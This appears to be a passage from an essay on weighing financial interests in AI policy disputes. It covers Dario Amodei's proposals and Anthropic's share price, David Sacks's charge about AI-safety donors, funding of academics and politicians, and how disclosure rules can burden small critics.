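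Karpf argued in September that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. Some of them would, because testing and embedded evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its revenue, and Anthropic already lets evaluators in. A limit on the whole industry's pace might also protect Anthropic's lead. But the proposed waiting period would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would first slow the leading company, and Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the race.

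Amodei wants the law to make every company wait at least four times as long as Anthropic has chosen to wait. He may want this because a company that waits alone falls behind, as his argument implies, or because he prefers rules that slow his rivals. If Anthropic voluntarily waited longer, that would be better evidence of concern than another essay.

Other reactions focused on Amodei's motives. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an earlier Washington Examiner opinion article about his June essay, claimed in its subtitle that his fears "conveniently crush his competition". If that is true, Congress has good reason to examine how his rules would affect smaller companies, but testing models for dangerous abilities could still be a good idea.

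Amodei and his co-founders can delay Anthropic's models without asking anyone, so his testimony about the delay deserves closer checking than his proposals do. The proposals can go through ordinary hearings and criticism, since they need votes in Congress and a president's signature. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. The mildest useful way to check the testimony is for Anthropic to let its evaluators publish their findings. If Anthropic prevented them from reporting, a committee would have good reason to ask for the records itself.

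### Anthropic's share price that day

Anthropic's shares rose 15.86 percent on the day the essay appeared, while the Nasdaq index rose 1.45 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Amodei's roughly 237 million shares gained about $3.5 billion. Fox Business reported both events in one headline, *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026), and a hurried reader could easily take "as" to mean "because".

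The shares had already risen 10.98 percent on the previous trading day, when there was no essay (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*). That made Amodei more than $2 billion richer on paper. When a newly listed stock moves this much on an ordinary day, it is hard to tell what caused any particular rise.

Investors had other reasons to buy that Monday. Technology shares were recovering generally, with the chip maker Micron up 7.3 percent at midday. 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), a Chinese market report, mentions rumours that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations. MarketWatch adds that investors were waiting for a cybersecurity announcement. The essay also revealed that the next model would be late, which might have lowered the price.

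Minute-by-minute prices could show whether the shares jumped when the essay appeared, but even a clear jump would show only what investors thought of it. They might have expected the rules to hurt Anthropic's competitors, which would support Karpf's view of the proposals' effects, or they might have been relieved that the delay was short. Neither a jump nor a fall would establish whether Amodei was sincere. Evidence about his motive would have to come from somewhere else, such as a message in which he discussed timing the essay to raise the price.

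### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". As Roytburg describes it, his charge combines three claims: that a few rich donors have spent more than $1 billion on the cause, that they run a network of groups from the top, and that their money explains why so many Americans distrust AI.

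The first claim is the easiest to check, because large foundations publish many of their grants and American charities file tax returns. Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk. She traced much of their money to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried. She named Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, as by far the largest donor. But her total covers efforts to study or reduce the risk of human extinction, including technical research, so it isn't the budget of a publicity campaign.

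The evidence of central control is weaker. The groups share donors and often use similar language, but donors may choose groups that already agree with them. Matthew Adelstein, the student who writes about effective altruism, called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks suggested. Instructions from a donor telling several groups what to say would be much better evidence for Sacks's claim.

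The third claim has the least support. Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides how much effective altruists spend there, including who controls the press. Adelstein also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which aren't the dangers these donors emphasise. He has a side in the dispute, but readers can check his claim against opinion polls. Sacks would have a stronger case if people who had seen the groups' material distrusted AI much more than similar people who hadn't.

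A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that the organization supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work". The reply is a statement of aims, so the organization's list of grants is better evidence of what it supports.

Some of the donors who paid for warnings about AI also invested in a company that sells it, a point Sacks could fairly have stressed. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Strict rules might raise the value of such a stake by holding back rivals or lower it by slowing sales. A group that takes money from these donors should say so when it comments on Anthropic. Its staff depend on donors who are worried about AI, so their statements deserve the same caution as an executive's.

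Sacks had financial interests of his own. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with AI ties that his policies could help. He dismissed the report as a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said that he had followed the government's ethics rules and that the job had cost him money. Both claims may be true, but someone who sells some investments can still gain from policies that help the ones he keeps. A dated list of the AI stakes he held while advising the president would let people judge whether he stood to gain.

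Sacks's investments don't discredit his reassurance, just as having rich backers doesn't discredit a warning. His figure for the donations may be about right, but he hasn't shown that the money caused the distrust. Even if it did, that wouldn't settle whether the warnings are true.

A later criticism by Sacks can be judged with less attention to his finances. In August 2026 he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", comparing the proposed regulation to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Readers can judge that exchange by how licensing affected aviation or medicine, without knowing what either man owns.

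Sacks couldn't make policy alone even in 2025, but he advised a president who could. That justified more disclosure from him than from an ordinary investor. Now that he has left the post, public criticism is enough for most of what he says, unless he is privately lobbying officials, as he was when he called Trump about the testing order.

### Professors and politicians

Many academics who comment on AI companies have taken money from them. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. As with company-sponsored drug trials, this funding is a reason to check the academics' studies first, but it isn't enough to reject them.

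How easily others can repeat a study often matters more than who paid for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thank the Stanford Digital Economy Lab for funding and ADP for its data. A careful reader might ask who funds the lab, but the greater difficulty is that other economists need ADP's permission to see the same records. Fairlie and Wu used a public survey, so a critic who suspected them of bias could repeat the analysis without asking about their grants.

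With politicians, it helps to know whether the opinion or the money came first. Alex Bores called OpenAI's policy proposals vague in October 2026, after a super PAC network that Amodei helped fund had backed him in his primary. But in June 2025, before that network existed, the New York legislature passed an AI safety bill Bores co-wrote, so the money probably followed his views. Anyone can also read OpenAI's proposals and decide whether they are vague.

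Bernie Moreno, who told Amodei to stop alarming people, deserves the same treatment. Cryptocurrency super PACs spent about $40 million to help him win his Senate seat in 2024. One of their largest donors was Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders later helped pay for the campaign against AI regulation. This connection is a reason to ask whether he discussed his letter with them. Whatever the answer, his question about whether Amodei's warnings were consistent with selling shares was a good one.

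For both men, a change of position soon after the money arrived would be much more suspicious than the money itself. Legislators' votes are public and campaign groups must report their spending, so reporters can usually work out which came first without new powers.

### Do equal rules favour the powerful?

Treating a billionaire and a three-person nonprofit alike may seem unfair, because their mistakes have different consequences. An advocacy group that exaggerates a danger may waste a few legislators' time, but if an executive underestimates one, his company may release a model that helps criminals shut down hospitals.

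The six steps allow for this because everyone faces the same questions, even though the answers will differ. Public criticism is usually enough for a group that can only persuade people, while an executive who can release the model himself may have to open his records. Equal treatment also doesn't require equal attention. A newspaper with one AI reporter should have her spend more time on Sam Altman than on a blogger who dislikes him.

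Power also changes with the situation. When Sacks attacked the safety groups, he worked for a president who commanded federal agencies, and some of the groups had only a handful of staff. Moskovitz is a billionaire who criticises the industry's speed, and his grants affect which researchers have jobs. A rule that scrutinised only AI executives would not cover either man.

Judging statements one at a time doesn't answer the whole objection, because it doesn't change how many each side can make. A company can send lobbyists to fifty offices in a week, while its critics may manage three. Even if every listener weighs each claim perfectly, the company's claims will be the ones most legislators hear. Fixing that requires other measures, such as public funding for independent experts or limits on political money.

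### When disclosure hurts small critics

People can also use demands for disclosure against their critics. In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project, for documents about their funding and other matters. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Nathan Calvin of Encode said Musk didn't fund his group, and Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said the subpoena had made it hard to buy insurance.

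Even a fair request places a heavier burden on a small group. Suppose a law required everyone who lobbies on AI to publish an audited account of their funding, at a cost of $50,000 a year. That would take a tenth of a nonprofit's $500,000 budget, but only a millionth of a company's $50 billion revenue. The company might willingly pay it if the rule silenced some of its critics.

Donors may also have good reasons to stay private. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their largest donors. The conservative charities that brought the case feared harassment of their supporters. A researcher at an AI company who donates to its critics might reasonably fear losing her job.

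Because of these problems, disclosure should be narrower, but it should still apply to critics. A group could name only the donors who provide more than, say, a tenth of its budget, and only when it lobbies or testifies about a company or law in which those donors have a stake. One sentence on its website would usually be enough, with no audit. Smaller donors, such as an employee who gave $200, could remain anonymous.

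Congress could apply a similar rule to witnesses. The House of Representatives already asks outside witnesses to disclose certain federal grants and payments from foreign governments. It could use the same form to ask about large payments from AI companies, their investors and their organised opponents. An executive, a professor and a campaigner would each need a few minutes to fill it in. If small groups stopped testifying after the rule took effect, Congress should raise the payment threshold for disclosure.
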